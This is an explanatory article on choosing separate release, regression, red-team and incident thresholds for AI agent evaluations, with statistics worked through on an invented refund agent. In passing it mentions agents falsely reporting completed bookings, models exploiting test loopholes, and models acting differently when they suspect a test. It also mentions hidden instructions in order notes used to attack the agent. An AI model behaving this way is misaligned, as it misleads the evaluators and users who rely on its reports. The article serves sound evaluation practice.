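# Setting separate launch, regression, red-team and incident thresholds for AI system evaluations

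## Four decisions that rest on evaluation results

An evaluation gives an AI system inputs and scores what it does with them. Most evaluations today test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, or agents, which are language models that can also use tools, for example to search, run code or change a database record. The organisations that build and deploy these systems use the scores to answer four recurring questions: whether the system is fit for release, whether the latest change has made it worse, whether it withstands people who are trying to break it, and whether something has happened, in live use or in testing, that someone must deal with immediately.

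Each decision needs a threshold, meaning the value of a measurement at which the decision changes. One threshold doesn't work for all four decisions, mostly because they compare different things and mistakes in some are more serious than in others.

### From a test to a decision

Much of the working vocabulary appears in Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and developers run several trials because a model can respond differently to the same request. A grader scores the attempt and can be code, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a person. What the grader checks matters a lot. For a flight-booking agent, the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the agent's closing message will pass an agent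 that says it booked a flight but didn't.

A metric summarizes the graded trials as a number, such as the share of tasks passed. Whether 10% is a strong or poor result depends on the baseline, which is the version or result that evaluators compare the new one against. *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends human or AI baselines where the purpose of the test calls for them. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

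A threshold turns the metric into a decision, provided that somebody fixed it in advance and wrote down what follows from crossing it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has a neat pair of cases from April 2026. OpenAI had defined a "High" level of cyber capability beforehand. GPT-5.5's results reached that level, and the company added safeguards, launched a programme of trusted access and published the results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on one of the same cyber tests, with six complete runs in ten against GPT-5.5's two in ten. But Anthropic's scaling policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under that policy. (Whether the company took precautions for other reasons is a separate matter.)

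A gate is a point in development or release that a system passes only if it meets its thresholds. Software teams used gates long before language models existed. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant with three possible results for each new version: promote it, hold it until the engineers have looked at it, or roll it back.

### The four decisions compared

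This discussion uses one invented example throughout, a retailer's customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and its developers test it on 1,000 cases. The figures are invented too, but this kind of system is fairly ordinary. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for such an agent. Graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket, all within ten turns of conversation. A language model separately judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy.

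The retailer decides whether to release the agent by comparing its test results with a fixed requirement. To check for deterioration, it compares the new version with the old one, for example by testing whether the agent still handles the same refunds after an engineer rewrites its instructions. Tests of resistance to attack add an opponent, perhaps a customer who pretends to be someone else or hides instructions in an order note. Incident response mostly concerns real conversations, which the retailer compares with the agent's normal behaviour or with a list of things that must never happen.

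A decision can go wrong through a false alarm, which means acting when nothing is wrong, or a miss, which means failing to act when something is. The table describes both for each decision. Companies divide the work differently, so the last two columns show only one sensible arrangement.

| Decision | Question asked | What the team compares | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Who acts | How quickly |
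|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Is the system good enough for users? | Test results with a fixed requirement | A useful product waits while the team reworks something that was fine | Users meet the faults, possibly all of them at once | The person who owns the release; senior management where the stakes are high | Days to weeks |
| Detection of deterioration | Has this change made the system worse? | The new version with the previous one, on the same tasks | Engineers hunt for a fault that isn't there, and a good change waits | Quality slips, sometimes over several releases before anyone notices | The engineers who made the change | Minutes to hours, at every change |
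| Resistance to attack | Can someone who is trying make the system do what it must not? | The attackers' results with the most that the organisation will tolerate | Extra defences slow the system down and turn away honest users | One working method spreads, and other people repeat it | A security or safety team that can block the release | Days to weeks before release, and again when a new attack appears |
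| Incident response | Is something going wrong that needs action now? | Live behaviour with normal behaviour, or with a list of forbidden events | Staff stop a healthy service, and after enough false alarms they stop reacting | The harm continues and grows until somebody notices | The engineer on call, then whoever leads the response | Minutes to hours, depending on the incident's severity level |

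Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security in agents, with different requirements for successive gates. When a team replays known incidents against a new version, they want no regressions on the most important scenarios. In simulation and under attack, they want caps on catastrophic events and successful attacks. With a small share of live traffic, they want few anomalies and an automatic return to the old version when the agent breaks a rule. They reject a single success-rate target for every setting, arguing that the remaining risk varies with the domain and with how much the agent does unsupervised. Their suggested cap on catastrophic events, below 0.1% on high-risk scenarios, is only a rule of thumb.

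### Capability and regression evaluations

Even among ordinary quality tests, the same score can be good or bad. Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well, and its designers should pick tasks that the agent mostly fails, so that the pass rate has room to improve. A regression evaluation checks that the agent still handles everything it used to handle, and the agent should pass nearly 100% of the time. A 40% pass rate is therefore unremarkable in a new capability evaluation, but in a regression evaluation it would mean that something is badly broken.

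Tasks move from the capability group to the regression group, or "graduate" in Anthropic's term, as the agent improves. Once the team has launched and tuned the agent, and it passes a set of hard tasks at a high rate, the team keeps running those tasks continuously to catch any decline. The team is now testing whether the agent can do the tasks reliably, rather than whether it can do them at all. Some companies run a separate suite for each purpose. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, now has one for quality and another for regressions.

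Scores at either extreme deserve some suspicion. An evaluation that an agent passes 100% of the time can still detect a decline, but not an improvement. Anthropic warns that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is most likely broken. A launch threshold that requires passing broken tasks would be impossible to meet.

In Anthropic's guide, "capability" refers to ordinary useful work. But developers of the most powerful models also set capability thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and a high score on those evaluations is a cause for concern.

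### One success in k tries, or k out of k

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its trials. How good that is depends on how many tries it gets and how many of them have to work. Two metrics capture the difference. The metric pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries. The metric pass^k is the probability that all k tries succeed. If the agent has the same chance p of success on every trial, and the trials are independent of one another, then:

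- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

In Anthropic's example, the chance of success on each try (p) is 75% and the number of tries (k) is three. The chance that all three tries succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is just over 98%. The gap is wider with ten tries, where at least one success is practically certain but all ten succeed only about 6% of the time.

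Which metric to use depends on the product. Pass@k is a fair measure for a coding tool that can propose several solutions when the user needs only one that works. Customers expect the refund agent to work every time, so pass^k fits it better. Attacks are closer to the pass@k case, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. An attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that work, is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also state how many attempts they allowed.

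The formulas assume that every trial has the same chance of success. Suppose agents A and B both average 75% over a set of tasks. If A has a 75% chance on each task, its pass^3 is 42%. If B always solves three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. The average success rate is the same for both agents, though they need quite different handling. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, makes this point about real agents. Developers can target failures that fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks in each run.

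Counting successes over repeated runs is more practical than relying on the formula. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to define capability as the average share of runs that succeed, and reliability as the share of tasks that succeed in every run.

There is decent evidence that the gap is large in practice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, running each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, even with deliberate randomness turned off wherever the provider allowed it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. The study covers only two benchmarks, and reliability improved more on the customer-service one than on the general-assistant one, so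 the size of the gap probably varies a good deal between kinds of work.

### Why one number cannot serve all four

A system that scores 92% can meet a launch requirement of 90% and still be worse than the previous version, which scored 97%, because the two comparisons use different baselines. If the test set contained no attacks, the score also doesn't measure how well the system resists them. The International Network treats red-team testing, in which testers deliberately probe a system for weaknesses, as a separate kind of evaluation with its own methods. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their twelve reliability measures, so an agent could do well on all of them and still be fooled by a fraudster.

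Knowing a system's score is also not enough to decide what to do about it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the step from a model's performance to a decision rule as a separate inference, with its own conditions to check. If a system scores 90% on some task, a company still needs evidence about how the remaining 10% would affect users before it can conclude that 90% is good enough for release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a similar argument, using a law firm as the example. The firm's own study of reviewed memos can justify using a system for one type of request, as long as a lawyer must check the output. The study does not justify using the system for another type of request, and the firm has to reconsider even the original use when the system is updated.

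Averages can hide the worst failures. Accuracy counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted production database as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. On their customer-service benchmark, the most common type of violation was a wrong charge or refund. The acceptable failure rate also depends on human oversight. They suggest that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

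Giving safety failures more weight than clumsy wording in a single score would help a little, but any weighted average lets gains in one place offset losses in another. A large enough improvement in everyday helpfulness could offset a few more fraudulent refunds, which a hard limit on those refunds would not allow. Even ideal weights would leave open which baseline to use and how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. The International Network illustrates the second choice with hiring software, where one employer may care most about not overlooking strong candidates while another wants to filter out the unqualified. An engineer can rerun a regression test ten times because of false alarms, but shutting down a live service ten times would itself be a disaster.

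Anthropic's experience with Claude Code, its coding agent, shows why live signals need a separate threshold, since user complaints can be valid even when evaluations find no problem. The company began investigating complaints about the agent in early March 2026. It later explained that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither staff use nor evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Several separate changes were responsible, including an instruction to be less wordy, which the company added on April 16 and removed on April 20 after it had hurt coding quality. According to InfoQ (2026), the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

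Four thresholds take more work to maintain than one, which small teams will notice, but they don't require four separate collections of tests. Qi and colleagues recommend that teams replay past incidents and earlier red-team attacks at every change to the system. If a customer once talked the refund agent into paying out on someone else's order, the developers can save that conversation, run it against every later version, and allow no failures.

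## How a score becomes a pass or a fail

The refund agent must succeed in at least 90% of conversations, and it scores 92% in testing. Whether that is a pass depends on how many cases the test contained, how similar they were, how accurately the graders scored them, and whether real customers behave like the ones in the test.

The 90% should be based on how many failures the retailer can tolerate in real use. Suppose it handles 20,000 conversations a day and has enough human staff to rescue 2,000 failed ones. The agent can then fail 10% of the time. The retailer would tolerate far fewer failures of some other kinds. For example, it might accept ten unauthorised refunds a day, which is 0.05% of conversations. A test only estimates the failure rates in real use, so the retailer also has to decide how sure it wants to be that they are within these limits.

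### Costs and the probability of a problem

Let p be the probability that a problem is real, for example that the agent's true success rate is below 90%. If the retailer holds the release and nothing was wrong, it pays the cost of a false alarm. If it releases the agent and the problem was real, it pays the cost of a miss. On average, holding costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm and releasing costs p × C_miss, where both are extra costs compared with making the right decision. Holding is cheaper when:

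- p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a needless delay costs 1 unit and a bad release costs 19, the retailer should hold whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

The ratio differs among the four decisions because each involves a different action. If a missed deterioration would cost 49 times as much as rerunning a regression test, a 2% chance of one is enough to justify the rerun. For extra defences against attackers, the ratio might be 1 to 99 and the threshold 1%, because a trick that produces free refunds will spread. If needlessly shutting down the live agent would cost as much as an incident, the retailer should shut it down only when an incident is more likely than not. Waking an engineer costs far less, so its threshold should be far lower.

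These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but even rough figures help. If a miss costs between 10 and 30 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is between about 3% and 9%, which is narrow enough to use. The rule is much less useful for catastrophes, where an estimate of the cost could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so a fixed limit is easier to defend.

### The lower bound

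A different set of 1,000 cases would have produced a slightly different score. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a lower bound on the true success rate and compare the bound, instead of the score, with the 90% requirement. For a score s on n independent cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound is approximately:

- lower bound = s − 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far scores typically stray from the true rate by chance. The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. The bound is one-sided because the retailer is only concerned that the agent may be worse than its score suggests.

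With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points and the lower bound is 90.6%, so the agent passes. With the same score on 200 cases, the standard error is 1.9 points and the lower bound is 88.8%, so the agent fails.

Error bars of this kind were rare in language model testing until recently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out the standard formulas for the field. He treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and asks evaluators to report the number of questions and the standard error next to every score.

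The 5% in this bound and the 5% in the cost rule are slightly different probabilities. With a 95% bound, an agent whose true rate is exactly 90% would wrongly pass about one test in twenty. The cost rule uses the probability that this particular agent's true rate is below 90%, and calculating that requires a starting belief about the rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After x successes in n cases, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. For the refund agent, the probability that the true rate is below 90% is then about 2% after 1,000 cases and about 20% after 200. With costs of 1 and 19, the retailer should release the agent after the 1,000-case result and hold it after the 200-case result, so the two methods agree here.

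### Small samples and extreme scores

The formula above relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in Bowyer and colleagues' title), which guarantees a bell curve only when the sample is large. The formula fails most visibly when the score is near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 20 of its tests, s(1 − s) is zero and the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, even though 20 passes can't prove that the agent will never fail.

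Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true success rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Beta method did well, and so did the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula whose lower bound is:

- lower bound = [s + z²/2n − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

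With z again set to 1.645, the Wilson lower bounds for the refund agent are 90.5% with 1,000 cases and 88.3% with 200, so neither decision changes. The choice of formula can matter when a result is close to the threshold. An agent that succeeds in 186 of 200 cases passes under the normal formula, with a lower bound of 90.03%, but fails under Wilson's, with a lower bound of 89.4%.

Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title of the Bowyer paper suggests. Miller recommends the normal formula for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. Bowyer and colleagues give no exact cut-off, and they seem right to argue that nobody needs one, because the better methods take one line of code and do no worse on large tests. The two papers also differ on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results.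 Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages, while Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable on small tests.

### How many cases to run

A good agent can fail a small test through bad luck. By the Wilson formula, an agent needs 916 successes in 1,000 cases, or 187 in 200, to show that its true success rate is above 90%. An agent whose true rate is 92% would pass the 1,000-case test about 70% of the time but the 200-case test only about a quarter of the time. With 200 cases, the retailer would therefore hold back a good agent about three times in four.

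To choose the number of cases in advance, the team needs the required rate b, and the true rate t that it hopes the agent has. For an 80% chance of passing, the approximate number is:

- n = [(1.645 × √(b(1 − b)) + 0.84 × √(t(1 − t))) / (t − b)]²

If the bar b is 90% and the agent's true rate t is 92%, the number of cases needed, n, is about 1,300. An agent with a true rate of 95% would need fewer than 200, because its rate is much further above the bar. A team with a small test set can therefore still use a strict bar, as long as its agent's true rate is well above it.

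Comparing two versions on the same questions needs a different calculation. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and he suggests new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

### When the test finds no failures

Now suppose that the agent made no unauthorised refunds in 1,000 cases. If the true rate is r, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − r)^1,000. The retailer can rule out any r that would make a clean test very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so:

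- r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, no failures in 1,000 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 60 unauthorised refunds a day at 20,000 conversations a day. The true rate may be lower, but the test can't show that. One failure in the 1,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.47%, or 95 refunds a day.

The rule also gives the number of cases needed to support a chosen limit. To show that there are no more than ten unauthorised refunds a day, the retailer needs about 6,000 cases with none. Showing that there is no more than one a day would take 60,000. Qi and colleagues' suggested cap of 0.1% on catastrophic events needs about 3,000. Few teams can write that many realistic cases by hand, so they must accept a weaker guarantee or limit the damage another way, for example by having a person approve large refunds. Monitoring live traffic can eventually provide enough cases,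 but any unauthorised refunds it reveals will already have been made.

### Cases that resemble one another

Every calculation so far assumes independent cases. But test writers often take one real complaint and rewrite it ten ways, and an agent that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

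Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results from one source are. It runs from 0, where sharing a source makes no difference, to 1, where all cases from one source succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If the retailer's 1,000 cases are ten versions each of 100 complaints, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The test is then equivalent to about 357 independent cases, the lower bound drops to 89.6%, and the agent fails.

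ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a value of about 0.74 on a set of school maths problems generated from templates, and about 0.04 on software repairs from a dozen code repositories. At those values, the retailer's 1,000 cases would be worth about 130 or about 750 independent cases. In the maths test, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore this effect, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The maths results come from a single small model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the mechanism is general.

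Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how far results within each group move together. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method works well only when there are many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated tests, intervals based on clustered errors were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. Qiu tried a clustered bootstrap on 40 software tasks from a single repository, and its intervals never contained the true score, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from just one. He instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts, but coverage still fell short for pass@16.

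Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If all ten versions of each complaint produce the same behaviour, 1,000 clean results count as only 100, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%.

### Running the same case several times

Running 200 cases five times each produces 1,000 results, but they aren't 1,000 independent cases. Miller warns against pooling them and recommends averaging the runs of each case first. *scBench* (2026), a test for agents that analyse gene-activity data, averaged three runs of each task and calculated the interval from the 394 task averages rather than 1,182 separate results.

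Running each question more than once removes some of the noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against reducing the noise by turning down the model's randomness setting, because that changes the system under test and can increase the variation between questions.

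How much repeated runs help depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, the standard formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, where more runs per question can narrow them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

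The retailer needs generalized accuracy for its launch decision, since customers won't repeat the test cases word for word. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a list of old failures that must never come back. Keller and colleagues also propose mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. These gave narrower intervals in NIST's trials with 22 language models, but they require more assumptions about the data. Miller's methods and those of Bowyer and colleagues need less modelling and are probably enough for a simple pass or fail.

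NIST has also drafted general guidance on automated testing, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened the draft for comment in January 2026. Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement because an agent's consistency matters too. The team should therefore keep the individual results as well as the average.

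### Graders that make mistakes

A 92% score means that the grader passed 92% of the conversations. Two numbers describe the grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful conversations that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed ones that it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the measured rate and the true one:

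- measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language model graders:

- true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the refund agent's grader passes 98% of the good conversations but catches only 60% of the bad ones. The corrected success rate is 0.52/0.58, or 89.7%, which puts the agent below the bar even before subtracting a margin for sampling error.

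To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people must label a sample of conversations, and good agents produce few failures to label. If the reviewers find only 20 bad conversations, the true specificity could easily be 50% or 70% instead of 60%, which would make the corrected rate 87.5% or 91.2%. An extreme example is *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a specificity estimate rested on three labels and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

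*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It also considers PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled success rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the grader's pass rate on the full test and its pass rate on the labelled sample. This adjustment doesn't divide by a small number. With the older correction, though, the team can reuse its estimates of sensitivity and specificity for a new version of the agent, provided the grader makes the same kinds of errors on it.

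Grader errors are most dangerous when the score looks perfect. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, the language model grader caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If the refund agent's grader were that weak and reported no unauthorised refunds in 1,000 cases, the limit on the true rate would be 1.5%, or 300 a day, instead of 0.3%. The retailer could calculate that limit only if it knew how much the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* concludes that without independent human checks, a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate. For unauthorised refunds, the retailer has a better option, because code can compare every refund in the database with the rules.

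Human graders and answer keys can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers found wrong answers in the key of a customer-service benchmark, which penalised agents for correct solutions. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form displayed the automated grader's verdict, which nudged people towards agreeing with it. Reviewers should label conversations before they see the automated grader's verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that the labelled sample should be representative.

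### Tests that don't resemble real use

None of these intervals accounts for test cases that don't represent real customers' requests. Suppose the 1,000 cases contain only simple requests, but a fifth of real customers bring several problems at once. If the agent succeeds with 92% of the simple requests and 75% of the complicated ones, its real success rate is 88.6%. Testing more simple cases would narrow the retailer's interval around 92% without correcting the error.

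When the team knows the real mix of conversations, it can test each type separately and weight the results by each type's share. In Qiu's software tests, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each one had, moved the average score by three to four points. Reweighting by difficulty removed most of the error.

Developers also make the test unrepresentative when they adjust the agent's instructions until it does well on the test cases. The International Network calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the cases for the final test and never looking at them while tuning. That would leave the retailer with 200 to 300 of its 1,000 cases for the final test, and with 200, a score of 92% fails. But the International Network also says the number of cases matters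 more than the percentage, so the retailer could tune on fewer cases or write more.

Other problems are harder to correct with arithmetic. A model can exploit a loophole in the test, such as finding the answers in a file left behind, and evaluators catch this mainly by reading transcripts. A model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and the International Network warns that it can do so without mentioning the test.

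A team that can't measure the mismatch can leave a margin for it. If its earlier agents did about two points worse with customers than in testing, the retailer could require a lower bound of 92% instead of 90%. The agent would then need to score about 93.4% on 1,000 cases.

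## Launch thresholds for products and updates

The retailer needs its refund agent to reach a 90% success rate, follow the refund rules, answer within a reasonable time and explain its decisions clearly. Tests of these requirements produce separate results, which the retailer has to combine into one decision about whether to release the agent.

Teams combine results with four kinds of requirement:

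- A hard limit blocks the release however good the other results are.
- A minimum level is the lowest acceptable score on one measurement. A version that narrowly misses it goes to a person for review, and someone with the authority may grant a waiver.
- A weighted score multiplies each result by its importance and adds them up, so a strong result can make up for a weak one.
- A warning is a signal that is too vague or uncertain to block a release automatically. A named person has to look into it and approve the release in writing.

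The retailer might use all four.

| Measurement | Kind of requirement | Threshold | If the agent misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | Hard limit | None in 6,000 test cases | No release |
| Successful conversations | Minimum level | Lower bound of at least 90% | Hold for review |
| Response time | Minimum level | 95% of replies within 10 seconds | Hold for review |
| Unease among staff who try the agent | Warning | Any tester raises a concern | The head of customer service investigates and decides |
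| Clarity, tone and running cost | Weighted score | None | Another version may rank higher |

The retailer applies the weighted score last, with no pass mark, and only to choose between versions that have met the other requirements. Among those versions, trading a little speed for a little clarity does no harm.

### What a weighted average can hide

Suppose the retailer relied on a weighted score alone, with a bar of 90.

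| Measurement | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 40% | 96 | 38.4 |
| Clarity and tone | 25% | 98 | 24.5 |
| Speed | 20% | 97 | 19.4 |
| Forbidden refunds refused | 15% | 60 | 9.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 91.3 |

The agent passes even though it grants four in ten requests for refunds that the rules forbid. If 1% of the 20,000 daily conversations contain such a request, the agent will make 80 unauthorised refunds a day, and the retailer can tolerate ten. An agent with perfect scores on everything else could pass while refusing only a third of these requests.

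Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the retailer doubles the weight on refunds to 30% and shrinks the others in proportion, this agent scores 85.8 and fails. But an agent that gives way to one customer in five would score 91.8 and pass, and it would issue 40 unauthorised refunds a day.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together after raising each one to the power of its weight, so a single low score reduces the total more than in an arithmetic mean. The original agent would still pass with 90.1, however. For this reason, *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a geometric mean but adds a hard limit. Its index combines four scores, for the agent's behaviour, its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence and the organisation's control over it. An agent needs 65 to qualify for release with caveats and 85 to count as fully ready. A serious fault,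 such as a prohibited use or a critical safety failure, caps the total at 64, which blocks release. The software also reports the total before the cap, because a blocked agent's capped score may not change even while developers are improving the agent.

Bousetouane scored 12 agents on one set of conversations and tested them again on a different set. Two agents scored exactly 80, but only one of them passed the second test. It had scored 96 for behaviour, while the other had scored 52 for behaviour and above 90 on everything else. The study is weaker evidence for the cap. Bousetouane reports that the cap slightly improved the index's predictions of failure, but in the published results every blocked agent was already below 65, so the cap changed nothing. A simple minimum score for behaviour would have separated the passes from the failures perfectly. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai,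 whose software calculates the index.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a more useful test of a hard limit. The harness gives a system that sorts support tickets a weighted score, but also blocks any version that violates policy, for example by asking customers for their passwords. Maiorano deliberately damaged the system's instructions and ran the altered versions on 60 tickets at a time. On one set of tickets, an altered version sorted seven points more accurately, completed slightly more tasks and answered faster, but its policy compliance fell from 97% to 88%. The harness rejected this version, which a team watching only accuracy and speed would have taken for an improvement. It also rejected a version whose compliance on another set of tickets had dropped by about two points, or roughly one ticket, which could easily have been chance.

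Teams also need a rule for missing results. Maiorano's weighted score leaves out any missing measurement and reports the omission alongside the total. If the refund test crashed in the example above, the remaining three measurements would give the agent 96.8, higher than its score with the test working. Bousetouane's index treats missing evidence as a reason to block, which is safer for any measurement with a hard limit.

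*ProdPilot* (2026), a tool that prepares AI-written software for deployment, applies its requirements in a sensible order. A project must first break no top-priority rule, then score at least 90 on an audit. Only then does a statistical model estimate whether the project will run. The project can still be rejected if the estimate is too low, but a high estimate can't make up for failing an earlier requirement. The developers had earlier tried replacing the audit score with the model's estimate while keeping the threshold at 90%. No project in their data could have reached that threshold, even with every fault fixed, because the estimates were on a different scale from the audit scores.

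Each separate bar gives a good agent another chance to fail through bad luck. If a good agent has an 80% chance of meeting each of five independent bars, its chance of meeting all five is 0.8^5, or 33%. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs about a 96% chance on each. For the earlier agent, with a true success rate of 92% and a bar of 90%, reaching that higher chance takes about 2,300 test cases instead of 1,300. The retailer should therefore reserve separate bars for faults that would make it stop a release.

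### Promote, hold or roll back

Maiorano's study of the marketing assistant tracks a gate built from minimum levels over four weeks of development. The assistant had eight specialised agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no outside customers yet. Each time the engineers merged a change, software tested the new version with a bank of questions. The questions came from staff conversations, earlier failures and invented attacks, and the main bank grew from 59 questions to 133 during the study.

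| Measurement | Bar for promotion | Automatic rollback | Results over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context preserved in longer research conversations | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% every time |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
| Research answers that cite evidence | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50% to 100% |
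| Response time that 95% of answers beat | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds, rolls back a version that falls below 70% of any threshold, and holds any other version. Over 38 runs and more than 20 internal releases, it promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back two.

The two rejected versions were the first two Maiorano tested. Both completed all their tasks, but only half of their research answers cited evidence. When Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the evidence bar, the gate promoted both. Removing the safety bar changed no decisions.

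This is decent evidence that a gate should measure more than task success, but fairly weak evidence for these particular thresholds. Both rejections had the same cause and came at the start, and the hold category was never used. Maiorano notes that no promoted version led to a rollback later, but the same gate was used to judge that, and there were no customers to contradict it. The study covers only one product.

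Maiorano set most of the bars from the assistant's earlier results. It had been completing 92% to 95% of its tasks, so a bar of 80% left room for harder questions. Citation results had ranged from 88% to 95%, and staff tended to give up on answers that took longer than 15 seconds. A bar that far below normal performance can still set the minimum for release. But task success could fall 12 points in one change and the assistant would still be promoted, so the gate needs a separate check for deterioration.

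The 70% rule is harder to defend. Maiorano describes the safety bar as near-zero tolerance, yet a version that failed a third of its safety tests would only be held for review. The rule becomes more lenient as the bar becomes stricter. For task success, the bar allows 20% of tests to fail and automatic rollback starts at 44%, about twice as many. For safety, the bar allows 5% and rollback starts at 33.5%, almost seven times as many. Maiorano suggests a 99% safety bar for healthcare, where rollback would start at 31 times the tolerated failures. Defining the rollback line by failures would make more sense. Setting it at twice the tolerated rate, for example, would mean a 90% pass rate for the 95% safety bar. The paper's pseudocode also treats every measurement as better when higher, so if applied to response time, it would roll back the fastest versions.

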